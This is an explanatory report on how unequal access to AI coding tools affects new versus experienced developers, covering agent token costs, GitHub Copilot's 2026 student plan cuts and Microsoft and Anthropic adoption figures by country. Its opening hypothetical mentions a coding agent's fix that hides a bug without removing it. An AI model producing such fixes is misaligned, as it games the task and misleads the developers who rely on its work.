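# Unequal access to AI coding tools and the gap between new and experienced developers

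## Three gaps between developers: access, use and returns

AI coding tools are programs that write, explain and correct software on request. Since 2021 they have spread quickly but unevenly through the software industry. Developers differ in which tools they can get, how much their plan or employer lets them use the tools, and whether anyone teaches them to use the tools well. Researchers disagree about whether these differences widen the gap between new and experienced developers.

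Ana and Ben are two hypothetical beginners of equal ability who finish the same programming course in the same month. Ana's employer pays for a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a software task in many steps, reading files, writing code and running tests. A senior colleague reviews Ana's work every week. Ben is still looking for a job, has a free plan with a small monthly allowance, and has nobody to ask for help. In the first month, Ana gives the agent a dozen real bugs to fix, while Ben's allowance runs out after two. Ana's colleague notices that one of the fixes hides the bug instead of removing it, and Ana learns to check for that. Ben accepts a similar fix and never finds out that the bug is still there. After a year, Ana has more finished work to show and is better at spotting bad code, so Ana gets the next interview and, later, the promotion.

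Ana could just as easily approve whatever the agent produces and learn very little, while Ben, whose usage allowance is limited, writes most of his code by hand and understands it. Or Ana's employer could decide that a senior developer with an agent doesn't need someone like Ana.

### Where the three levels come from

A digital divide is a lasting difference between groups in who can get a digital technology, use it well and benefit from it. The idea dates from the spread of the Internet. In 1995 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Falling Through the Net*, and a decade of research followed on who was online.

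Once most Americans were online, counting who had access became less informative. *Second-Level Digital Divide* (Hargittai, 2002) therefore studied only people who already had it. Hargittai asked 54 randomly chosen Internet users from a New Jersey county to find five things online, including tax forms and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. Half found all five. Among those who did, the fastest took about two and a half minutes and the slowest about thirty. Hargittai called this difference in skill a second-level digital divide. The sample was small. It was also richer and better educated than the country as a whole, so the national spread was probably wider.

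The third level concerns results. Using a representative Dutch sample, *The third-level digital divide* (van Deursen and Helsper, 2015) found that the Internet benefited people of higher social status more. Their advantage lay in what they achieved online rather than how extensively they used it.

For AI coding tools the three levels become three gaps:

- The access gap is a difference in which tools people can get, at what quality and with how much allowed use.
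- The use gap is a difference in how often and how skilfully people with access use them.
- The returns gap is a difference in what people gain from the same amount of use, in output, learning, pay or jobs.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity: whether a person can use an agent at all, how capable it is, and how many the person can run. It also distinguishes between a tool being on offer and a person being able to take up the offer. Ben may live in a country where the best agent is legal and on sale, but lack the money, language or know-how to use it. Know-how can be the biggest obstacle. For *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues interviewed 23 Americans who rarely or never used AI chat programs, and many wanted to learn but had found no one to show them. Ben has a similar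 problem because he lacks a mentor, although would-be programmers start with more technical confidence than the members of the general public in that study.

### From autocomplete to agents

The earliest of the current tools worked like autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, previewed in 2021, suggested the next few lines as a developer typed, and the developer accepted or rejected them. Chat tools came next. A developer described a problem to ChatGPT, then pasted, ran and corrected the returned code by hand. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written code on GitHub, where many developers store and share their work, jumped soon after the launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. With a coding agent, the developer states a task, and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

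That loop is expensive because an agent sends the model the whole history of the task again at every round. AI companies count text in tokens, small units of a few characters each. If each round adds *k* tokens to the history, then *n* rounds require *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of input. With *k* at 2,000, ten rounds take 110,000 tokens and fifty rounds take 2.55 million, about 23 times as many. Providers charge less for text that the model has just processed, which reduces the effect.

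In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and input accounted for most of the cost even after the discount. On *CangjieBench* (2026), a set of tasks in a little-used programming language, the same model used roughly 1,000 tokens per task when it simply wrote an answer, about 35,000 inside one agent program, and well over 200,000 inside another. On a benchmark of long tasks cited in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), the first attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens.

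When AI coding tools only offered autocomplete, typing speed limited how much a developer could use them, so a flat monthly fee could cover nearly everybody. Agents have no such limit, so the size of the allowance starts to matter. Employers with money treat heavy use as a sign of good work. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) opens with a remark by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that he would "go ape" if an engineer paid $500,000 had spent only $5,000 on tokens in a year. Ben is on a free plan and has no budget for tools.

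A bigger allowance does not bring proportionally more success. When Bai and colleagues ranked a model's four runs on the same fault by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The problem for someone on a small plan is that costs are hard to predict. The most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and sometimes up to thirty times as much. The models predicted their own token use poorly and always underestimated it, and failed attempts also use tokens. A company spreads these losses over thousands of tasks, but Ben can lose a month's allowance to one bad run. A beginner is probably also slower to notice that an agent is making no progress.

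### Levelling or seniority

There are two competing views of how AI coding tools affect beginners. On the levelling view, beginners gain most because AI passes on experts' knowledge to people who lack it. On the seniority view, AI benefits people who can specify a task precisely and check the result, and it takes over the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from.

The best-known evidence for levelling comes from customer support at a business software company. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers as the company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which workers could edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30 percent more. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant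 did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled workers gained little speed and lost a little quality. Workers kept some of the gain during software outages, when the suggestions stopped, which suggests that they had learned from the assistant. Those who had more exposure to the assistant and had followed its suggestions more closely kept the most. This evidence covers output and learning at one firm, in a job where a chat lasts minutes and a good answer usually already exists.

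In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues reviewed experiments with AI and found that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while results on complex tasks are mixed. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple tasks, so the literature as a whole may overstate how much AI narrows the gap between novices and experienced workers.

The seniority view rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring, as opposed to codified knowledge, which is written down. Ide (2025) built an economic model around it in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. Everyone in the model works first as a novice and then as an expert, and novices end up with the skill of the expert they worked beside. Places beside the best experts are scarce. Novices cannot borrow against future earnings to pay for one, and wages cannot fall below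 zero, so they can offer only their labour in exchange. When machines take over entry-level tasks, that labour is worth less to the best experts, who then take on fewer novices, leaving the rest with weaker mentors. Learning can therefore suffer even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. However, if the same technology cuts the time that supervision takes, the best experts may teach more novices than before.

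There are signs of the seniority pattern, but nobody has established its cause. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes South Korea, where leading technology companies stopped recruiting junior engineers in yearly cohorts. IT job postings fell by 43 percent between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4 percent of them were for entry-level jobs. The paper warns that the link to AI is hard to establish. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research on firms that adopted AI, where junior employment fell relative to senior employment. This was mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors, and dismissals played a small part. A general hiring slowdown would produce much the same pattern, since it affects newcomers first.

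*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that managers were less willing to use AI in place of an entry-level hire when the work needed judgement and knowledge of context, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Beginners might then keep their jobs and start on harder work, which the paper calls "seniorisation". The managers were responding to hypothetical tasks, so actual hiring may differ.

Both views can be right about different tools. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compared AI that only advises with AI that also does the work. In their model, advice-only AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their tasks. AI that works on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. If it is only as skilled as a routine worker, the least knowledgeable end up worse off. If it matches the experts,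 the least knowledgeable gain too, because expert help becomes cheap. On this reading, the support assistant is an adviser, and the move from chat to agents weakens the case for levelling. For a similar reason, Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling found with assistants would continue with agents. But Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can get the same AI and that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. Their model has no access gap, so it doesn't cover cases like Ben's free plan.

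### From access to promotion

A difference in tools leads to a difference in careers only through a series of steps: access, use, output, learning, hiring and promotion. The first two correspond to the access gap and the use gap, and a returns gap can appear in any of the other four. Developers who get jobs often get paid tools with them, so a small early difference can grow.

Research on the Internet gives some reason to expect one gap to lead to the next, and some reason for doubt. Van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues (2017), in *The Compoundness and Sequentiality of Digital Inequality*, surveyed 1,101 Dutch adults about their online skills, their uses of the Internet and the outcomes. Skills correlated with use, and use with outcomes. For employment, the correlation between use (such as looking for jobs online) and outcome (such as finding one) was 0.68, so use accounted for about 46% of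 the variation in outcomes. This somewhat overstates the link, because the researchers scored an outcome as zero for anyone who had never tried the matching activity. People who did well in one area of life did not always do well in another, and the researchers warn against assuming that closing one gap closes the next.

In software work, access to AI tools may not lead to use, and use may not lead to returns. An employer may buy licences that few people use. One study of code on GitHub suggests that beginners may use AI more than experienced developers but gain less from it. Workers can also produce more without learning, as when they hand in what the AI wrote unchanged, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe as "passive pasting". Better output need not lead to a job either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe wages, the demand for labour or the kind of people hired at the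 firm they studied, and they say a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more of them or build AI to replace them.

Two developers with the same agent and the same hours of use may still learn different amounts because only one of them has a mentor. A study that measured only access would miss this gap.

### Who counts as new

Studies define a new developer in three ways, depending mostly on the records available, and each way misclassifies some people. Payroll and census data contain birth dates, so studies that use them define "new" by age, often 22 to 25. Company records contain hiring dates, so studies that use them go by time at the company. Studies of public code count the years since a person became active on GitHub.

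| Measure | Counts as new | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A 24-year-old who has programmed since the age of 12 | A nurse who retrained at 35 |
| Time at the company | A developer with twenty years' experience who changed employers last month | A tester who took up programming after ten years at the same firm |
| Years on GitHub | A veteran of private company code who opened an account this year | A student who opened an account at school and wrote little until the first job |

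How a study measures experience can change its result even when the facts are the same. If an AI tool mostly helps people find their way around a company's unfamiliar code, a study that groups developers by time at the company would report large gains for new developers. Some of those gains would go to veterans who had just switched employers. A study that groups the same staff by age might find almost no difference between the groups.

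Another problem with using age is that workers grow out of the group. If a company stops hiring, its number of 22-to-25-year-olds shrinks every year even if nobody loses a job. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that its US employment data don't show first jobs, training or later careers, so a fall concentrated among the young shows where employment changed, but not that fewer people started their careers.

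## The free student plan of GitHub Copilot in 2026

Many people start using AI coding tools as students, before any employer pays for them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, gives verified students free access to its assistant Copilot, and nearly two million students were using it in March 2026. Over the next three and a half months, GitHub reduced what those students could do with it.

### March to June

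On 12 March GitHub moved its student users to a new plan, Copilot Student, which no longer let them pick GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet models. In an email to students, which Rana (2026) forwarded under the title *[Important Updates] GitHub Copilot for Students*, GitHub said it was making the change to keep Copilot free for millions of students. Students kept the same monthly number of premium requests, which Copilot then used to ration the stronger models. They could also still use an automatic mode, in which Copilot chose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The notice that GitHub (2026) published a day later mentioned only an updated line-up of models and sent readers to a forum for the details.

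Within two days, the forum post had 21 votes for and 2,874 against, along with more than a thousand comments, according to Briefly's *GitHub removes some models from free Copilot student plan*. Most commenters were disappointed, and many said the better models had helped them learn. A petition in Chinese and English, *要求恢复GitHub Copilot Pro学生权益*, asked GitHub to restore the models or let students keep the old terms at no extra cost. The people who voted against the change were about 0.14 percent of the plan's users, so the vote is a poor guide to what the average student thought, but it does show that hardly anyone on the forum defended the change.

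On 20 April GitHub stopped accepting new users on the Student plan and on Pro and Pro+, its paid plans for individuals. It cited the quality of service for "existing paying customers". Copilot Free, a smaller plan that anyone can join, stayed open. Students who already had the Student plan kept it, but those who applied in May could not get it. In *Cannot open a ticket*, a teacher, sgoodale-collab, complained that most of the class had passed GitHub's student check and still had no good AI to work with. Someone replied that the two-week course was already half over.

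GitHub also cut back the plans that individuals paid for. It removed the Opus models from Pro, tightened the usage limits and offered refunds. A week later it removed another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from the list that students could choose from.

GitHub began charging by token usage on 1 June. In mid-June, it began gradually reopening sign-ups after a pause of about eight weeks. On 24 June, with *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans*, GitHub made automatic model selection the only option on both free plans. Students, who had already lost access to a few models, could no longer choose a model at all.

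### From a flat fee to a meter

Until June, GitHub gave each Copilot subscriber a monthly allowance of requests, which more expensive models used up faster. A quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost a subscriber the same, as GitHub (2026) explained when it announced the new billing. By April, GitHub wrote, it was common for a handful of requests to cost the company more than the subscriber paid for the month. GitHub covered the difference, which was largest for the heaviest users of agents.

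The new system charges for the tokens themselves. GitHub multiplies the number of tokens by the model's listed price and converts the result into AI credits, worth one US cent each. The price depends on what happens to the text:

- text that the model reads for the first time, and stores so that it can reuse it
- stored text that the model reads again, which is much cheaper
- text that the model writes, which is the most expensive

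A typical agent session can serve as an example. Suppose that an agent works for fifty rounds, that each round adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and that the model itself writes 500 of those. In late November, GitHub's *How model pricing works* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $2.50 per million tokens for new text, $0.10 for rereading and $10 for writing. The sum is then:

- new text: 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 tokens, or $0.25
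- rereading: 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2.45 million tokens, or about $0.25
- writing: 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens, or $0.25

The session costs about 75 cents, or 75 credits. It would cost $5.35 if the model had to process the whole history again in every round at the ordinary input price of $2 per million tokens. The lower price for rereading stored text applies only for a limited time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic keeps the text for an hour on a subscription and by default for five minutes when a customer pays by the token. After a longer break, the model has to process everything again. At the end of the example session, that would raise the cost of reading the history for the next message from 1 cent to 25 cents. If Copilot's storage expires in a similar way, a student who stops for an hour to study what the agent wrote uses more credits than one who keeps clicking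 "accept".

Vague instructions also use up metered credits faster. In its advice on costs, Anthropic contrasts "improve this codebase", which sends the agent through many files, with a request to add a check to one named function in one named file. Beginners often don't know which function is at fault, so they can probably complete fewer tasks with the same number of credits.

GitHub also ended the option for subscribers who ran out of premium requests to continue with a cheaper model. Since June, chat and agents stop when the credits run out. Paying subscribers can then buy more credits at one cent each, but students have to upgrade to a paid plan or wait until the first of the next month. Unused credits expire on that day.

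The student plan meters every feature except code completion, the autocomplete that Copilot started with. Students get unlimited completions, while Copilot Free users get 2,000 a month.

### How far each allowance goes

GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* gives exact monthly credits for the paid plans, but GitHub mentions only "an allowance" for the Student plan. Roboin Blog's *GitHub removes manual model selection from Copilot Free and Student plans* (2026) put the allowance at 200 credits in June, and the table uses that figure. The table shows how many of the fifty-round sessions each plan covers at November prices with a light model, the mid-range one, and Anthropic's strongest public model.

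| Plan | Who pays | Price per month | Credits per month | Claude Haiku 5.5 (5 credits a session) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (75 credits) | Claude Fable 5.2 (250 credits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | GitHub | Free | 200 (reported) | 40 | 2 | Not offered |
| Pro | The developer | $10 | 1,500 | 300 | 20 | Not offered |
| Pro+ | The developer | $39 | 7,000 | 1,400 | 93 | 28 |
| Max | The developer | $100 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 266 | 80 |
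| Business | The employer | $19 per person | 1,900 | 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Enterprise | The employer | $39 per person | 3,900 | 780 | 52 | 15 |

The student row is the least certain. Students cannot choose any of these models, so the 40 and the 2 apply only if the automatic mode sends all their work to the light model or the mid-range one, respectively. Subscribers on paid plans get a 10 percent discount for using the automatic mode. GitHub's terms list no such discount for students, who have to use that mode.

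Real sessions can cost far more than the example. On the first day of the new billing, the technology journalist Ramel (2026) was facing a $180 bill for June. A malfunctioning formatting agent had used 1,227 of Ramel's 1,500 credits in a day, according to nocode.tech, which also found a user whose four agent sessions took 3,707 credits. That is about $9 a session, more than four times a student's reported monthly allowance. These complaints come from people with unusually bad bills, but GitHub advises users of its command-line tool to set spending limits above 30 credits because most calls to a model there cost more than 20. At that rate, 200 credits would run out in fewer than ten calls. GitHub's estimates for an automatic code review, another agent task, fall on both sides of the example: 25 cents for a light review, $1.50 for a balanced one and $10 for the most thorough.

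The Business and Enterprise rows understate what an employee can use, because a company pools its credits. A firm with 100 developers on the Business plan gets 190,000 credits a month. If 80 of them use 500 credits each, the other 20 can use 7,500 each at no extra cost, which is more than a Pro+ subscriber gets. When the pool runs out, the firm decides whether to pay for more or stop. From June to August, GitHub also eased the change for existing company customers by raising their monthly credits from 1,900 to 3,000 per person on Business and from 3,900 to 7,000 on Enterprise.

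The student plan offers lower-quality tools as well as less usage. In November GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise users only. A company's administrator has to switch Fable on, so having a job does not guarantee access to it either. Students also cannot use other companies' agents, which GitHub offers inside Copilot on some other plans.

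### Who pays for a professional's tools

Even a company plan covers little of what professionals now use. Anthropic says Claude Code costs its business customers an average of about $13 per developer for each day of use, and $150 to $250 a month. Nine in ten users stay below $30 a day. GitHub and Anthropic both charge by the token at list prices, so their figures are comparable. At $13 a day, the credits in a $19 Business seat would last a day and a half. A student's 200 credits would last the average Claude Code developer a little over an hour of an eight-hour day, and that developer's monthly usage costs 75 to 125 times what the student's monthly credits are worth.

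The difference has been growing. A July 2025 version of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic changed the daily figure to $13 in April 2026. A spokesperson said that neither the price nor the product had changed and that the new number reflected real usage. Anthropic sells the tool, and its average covers companies that have chosen to buy it, so the typical employer may spend less. Anthropic also doesn't break the figure down by experience, and a junior developer at one of these firms may use much less than a senior colleague.

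Employers pay for AI coding tools because they expect to profit from developers' output. If a developer costs a firm $10,000 a month, another $200 for tools adds 2 percent, which the firm recovers if the developer gets slightly more done. A student's coursework brings in no immediate income, so the student, a school, or a company such as GitHub that hopes for future customers has to pay for the tools. Whether $10 a month for Pro is a small or large sum depends on local pay.

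Someone on the Student plan can get better access within a day by joining a firm with Copilot Business. They then get a share of the firm's pool and, if the administrator allows it, the strongest models.

### The argument over the cuts

GitHub's reason for the cuts is credible. If two million students each used up 200 credits, the bill at list prices would be $4 million a month. With the Pro plan's 1,500 credits it would be $30 million, and at the lower end of what Anthropic's business customers spend it would be $300 million. The true cost would be well below these figures, since many students hardly use the plan and GitHub may pay less than list price. But a free plan that covered a professional's level of use would still be a huge subsidy, and GitHub was already losing money on some paying customers.

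GitHub also argued that students lost less than they thought. Its *Copilot Student GPT-5.3-Codex removal from model picker* (2026) described the automatic mode as a way to match each request with the strongest model for the job. According to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026), in June that mode could use GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, models of the kind that students had lost in March. The models it can use depend on the plan. Students can check afterwards which model answered, but they can't ask for a stronger one when the answer is wrong.

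Choosing a model is also one of the skills employers pay for. Anthropic tells companies that Sonnet handles most coding tasks well and that they should keep the more expensive Opus for complex design decisions and long chains of reasoning. Students on the free plan can't practise making that choice. But if Sonnet is enough for most professional work, exercises in a programming course rarely need a better model.

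Falling prices help students too. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that the automatic mode used in June, costs ten times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. The example session costs about 50 credits on the older model and 5 on the newer one, so a fixed allowance covers about ten times as much work wherever the newer model can do the job. In September GitHub released a preview of HydraFusion, which combines several models in one task. In GitHub's own tests it matched or beat Claude Opus 5 at a lower estimated cost. Mitchell (2026) reported in *GitHub launches HydraFusion preview for Copilot coding* that it works across Copilot plans through the command line. If that includes students, they can get close to the quality they lost, although each task still uses credits.

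Learners can also use Copilot Free, the $10 Pro plan, or an account with a model provider that charges by the token, where a session on a light model costs a few cents. Students who only want suggestions while typing have lost nothing, because the Student plan includes unlimited completion. The loss affects students who want to learn to work with agents, the tools companies now spend the most on.

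GitHub's announcements cover prices, models and limits, but not what students built, what they learned or who hired them, so they can't show whether the 12 March change harmed anyone's learning or career. A student who runs out of credits in the second week may fall behind, or may write the rest of the project by hand and understand it better. Because the change was sudden, researchers could estimate its effect by comparing students' public code before and after that date with paying subscribers' code over the same weeks. They would need to account for exams and the end of term, which also affect how much code students write.

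Students also lose the plan soon after they graduate, because GitHub checks every month whether they are still students. A graduate without a job, like Ben in the earlier example, then drops to Copilot Free, with fewer completions and no employer's pool to draw on. But GitHub gives Pro, with its 1,500 credits, free to verified teachers and maintainers of popular open-source projects. Most of the maintainers are probably experienced developers.

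## Use of AI tools in richer and poorer countries

GitHub lists its prices in US dollars, and ten dollars is a much larger part of a month's pay in Nairobi than in Toronto. Beginners in poorer countries may therefore start with less access to AI coding tools. Microsoft and Anthropic regularly publish figures on how AI use differs between countries. Microsoft estimates how many people use AI services from any company, while Anthropic measures how much people use its own assistant, Claude. Both sets of figures cover access and use, the first two steps by which a tool could help someone's career.

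### How Microsoft counts AI users

Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data, known as telemetry, unless the owner opts out. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, used these records to estimate what share of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI in 147 economies. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, calculate it in three steps:

1. Among Windows users with at least 90 minutes of use in a month, they work out how many visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Where few people share their data, they mix in the world average. If people opt in at half the average rate, the world average makes up half of that country's figure.
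2. They multiply the result by a factor between 0.1 and 1, which depends on how many computers and tablets the country has per working-age person.
3. They add people who use AI on a phone, assuming that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other web traffic. Then they subtract an estimate of the people they have counted twice.

Suppose that 30 percent of a country's Windows users visit AI services and that its computer factor is 0.5. Then 15 percent of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.2 times as much web traffic as computers, 18 percent use it on a phone. The researchers assume that phone use and computer use are unrelated, so 15 percent of the people who use AI on a phone also use it on a computer. That is 2.7 percent of working-age people, and subtracting them avoids counting them twice. The total is 15 + 18 − 2.7 = 30.3 percent.

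People who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone too, so the estimated overlap is too small and the total a little high, as the researchers acknowledge. The lower limit of 0.1 on the computer factor also raises the estimates for the poorest countries. Data from Russia, Iran and parts of China are limited.

Other methods can give very different answers. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that 97.5 percent of online Kenyan adults in one survey said they had used an AI tool in the past month, while another major report put Kenyan use at 8.7 percent. Misra and colleagues estimated that 7.8 percent of working-age Kenyans used AI in early 2025, or about 22 percent of Kenyans with Internet access. Counting only people who are online explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from who answers online surveys and what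 they count as an AI tool.

### The gap between North and South

Microsoft groups countries into a Global North and a Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. The table draws on Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Its second-quarter figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September edition of Microsoft's report.

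| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, and in percentage points it is. But the ratio has hardly changed, because use grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South from early 2025 to mid-2026. When two groups grow at the same rate from different starting points, the gap in percentage points widens until the leading group runs out of new users. In mid-2026, use in the South was still below the North's early-2025 level, so the South is more than a year behind.

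The averages also don't show how fast AI use has grown in some poorer countries. Twelve of the fifteen economies where it grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia, including Thailand, Mongolia, Laos and Vietnam as well as South Korea and Japan.

Much of the gap comes from basic infrastructure. According to Microsoft, 90.1 percent of people in the North use the Internet, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing AI users by Internet users gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, so the North-to-South ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3. This calculation is rough because the Internet figures include children and pensioners. Someone learning to program usually has a computer and a connection already, so the remaining obstacles are money, language, skill and whether companies sell their tools in that country.

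### Claude use by country and by US state

Anthropic divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A result of 1 means that the country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. Denmark scored 2.1 in Anthropic's January report (2026), so Danes used Claude about twice as much as predicted.

Anthropic uses the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly use is spread. It runs from 0, when every member of a group has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one member has everything. It is the average difference between two members picked at random, divided by twice the group's average. If use per person in four states is 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 2.5 and the average difference is 1.25 (including cases where the same state is picked twice), so the Gini is 1.25 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.25.

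Across US states, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top five states' share of per-person use had dropped from 30 to 24 percent between August and February. Among countries, however, the top 20's share of per-person use rose from 45 to 48 percent, and the Gini coefficient also rose.

Each reading covers a single week, and the February week fell during winter break for students in some countries. This partly explains why coursework dropped from 19 to 12 percent of conversations. Coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, so the three-point rise may be partly seasonal.

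Anthropic at first estimated that use per person would be equal across US states in two to five years. Its model measures each state's use per person relative to an equal level of 1, and assumes that the logarithm of this ratio is multiplied by a fixed fraction *β* every quarter. The simplest estimate of *β* was 0.77, so a state that starts at 2 would fall to 2^0.77, or about 1.7, after one quarter and to about 1.5 after two.

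Random error can also make states appear to even out. A state with an unusually high reading in August will probably be closer to average in November, even if nothing has changed there. Anthropic allowed for this by predicting each state's August use from the kinds of jobs people do there, which raised *β* to between 0.86 and 0.89. With data up to February, the estimated time for states to even out became five to nine years. States are still evening out, but more slowly than the first three months suggested.

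### How much income explains

Richer countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by GDP per head and by AI use, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anthropic found that 1 percent more GDP per head goes with 0.7 percent more Claude use per head. If that held at all income levels, a country with ten times the GDP per head of another would use Claude about five times as much per head.

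Microsoft's estimate multiplies each country's figure by a computer factor, and richer countries have more computers, which explains part of the correlation with income. Anthropic's index has no such factor and still rises with income, so the link is real, but Microsoft's 0.83 probably overstates it.

Misra and colleagues also give evidence that income alone does not explain differences in AI use between countries. They had separate estimates for 111 countries. In the 15 of these with the lowest Internet access, an average of 9 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with 17 percent across all 111. Among people with Internet access, however, the figure was 23 percent in those 15 countries and 20 percent in the others. The researchers conclude that lack of access limits AI use in these countries more than lack of demand does.

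That conclusion needs some caution, because people who are online in a poorly connected country are probably richer and better educated than their neighbours. Dividing by a low rate of Internet access also magnifies any error in the estimate. For example, the paper's full table puts AI use among connected people at 55 percent in Burundi, far above Switzerland's 33 percent, because it divides an average for East Africa by Burundi's very low Internet access. The group of 15 excludes such countries, but its figures rely on the same division.

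Among rich countries, income explains much less of the variation in AI use. In most of them, 25 to 45 percent of working-age people used AI in 2025. The United States and Denmark were near the bottom of that range, while the United Arab Emirates was far above it at 59 percent. By mid-2026 the United States had reached 33 percent and ranked 21st.

Language also affects AI use. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for training models, even after adjusting for GDP and Internet access. In South Korea, use rose from 25.9 to 30.7 percent within half a year as OpenAI's models improved in Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. But the government was also promoting AI at the time, and AI-made cartoon images had become very popular, so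 it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models' better Korean.

Across US states, income predicts Claude use less clearly than the kind of work people do. States with a larger share of workers in computing and mathematics use Claude more, and that share alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states. If the same holds between countries, part of the international gap reflects how many software developers each country has.

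### Developers within the national averages

A country with low average AI use can still have a group of developers who use it heavily. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide, according to the September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report*. Anthropic's explanation is that early users in countries with low use tend to be technical, and casual users arrive later. Coursework also takes up the largest share of use in the poorest countries, so many Claude users there are learners, some of whom will presumably become developers.

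Both companies' figures are weakest on coding tools. Microsoft's list of 19 services consists mainly of chat assistants and leaves out GitHub Copilot, and its Windows records don't include developers who work only on Mac or Linux. Anthropic's country breakdown covers its chat site, Claude.ai, but coding has been moving from there to Claude Code. A developer in Lagos who uses a coding agent all day could be missing from both companies' figures.

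The one figure Microsoft reports about code is how often developers upload changes to GitHub. In early 2026, developers in Japan did so 129 percent more often than a year before, compared with 78 percent more worldwide. Microsoft links this to better Japanese-language models. But AI agents can upload many small changes, and the count doesn't separate their work from human work. A later section covers a study of public GitHub code that estimates the AI-written share of code by country, which is a more relevant measure here.

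Neither company breaks its country figures down by age or years of programming. The figures can suggest that a beginner in Kenya is less likely to use AI than one in Norway, but they can't show whether the gap between beginners and experienced developers is wider in Kenya. It could be, because experienced developers there are more likely than beginners to have an employer who pays for AI tools.

### What a plan costs in monthly pay

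This comparison uses two monthly plans, one at $20 and one at $200. Anthropic's business customers spend close to $200 a month on the average developer using Claude Code. In February 2026, the average US wage for the kinds of tasks people brought to Claude.ai was $47.90 an hour, according to Anthropic. At that rate, a 160-hour month pays about $7,660.

The table's figures for India and Kenya are based on an assumed junior developer salary of three times GDP per head, which Misra and colleagues list as $2,481 a year for India and $1,952 for Kenya.

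| Who pays | Monthly pay | $20 plan | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| US worker on $47.90 an hour | $7,660 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Junior developer in India (assumed pay) | $620 | 3.2% | 32% |
| Junior developer in Kenya (assumed pay) | $488 | 4.1% | 41% |

The pay figures are rough, but the result doesn't depend much on them. An American junior earning half the wage in the table would spend about 5 percent of it on the larger plan, while an Indian developer earning ten times GDP per head would still spend almost 10 percent.

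A $20 plan is expensive but affordable for someone in India or Kenya with a job in software. A student or job seeker may not be able to afford one. Few people in either country could pay for a $200 plan themselves.

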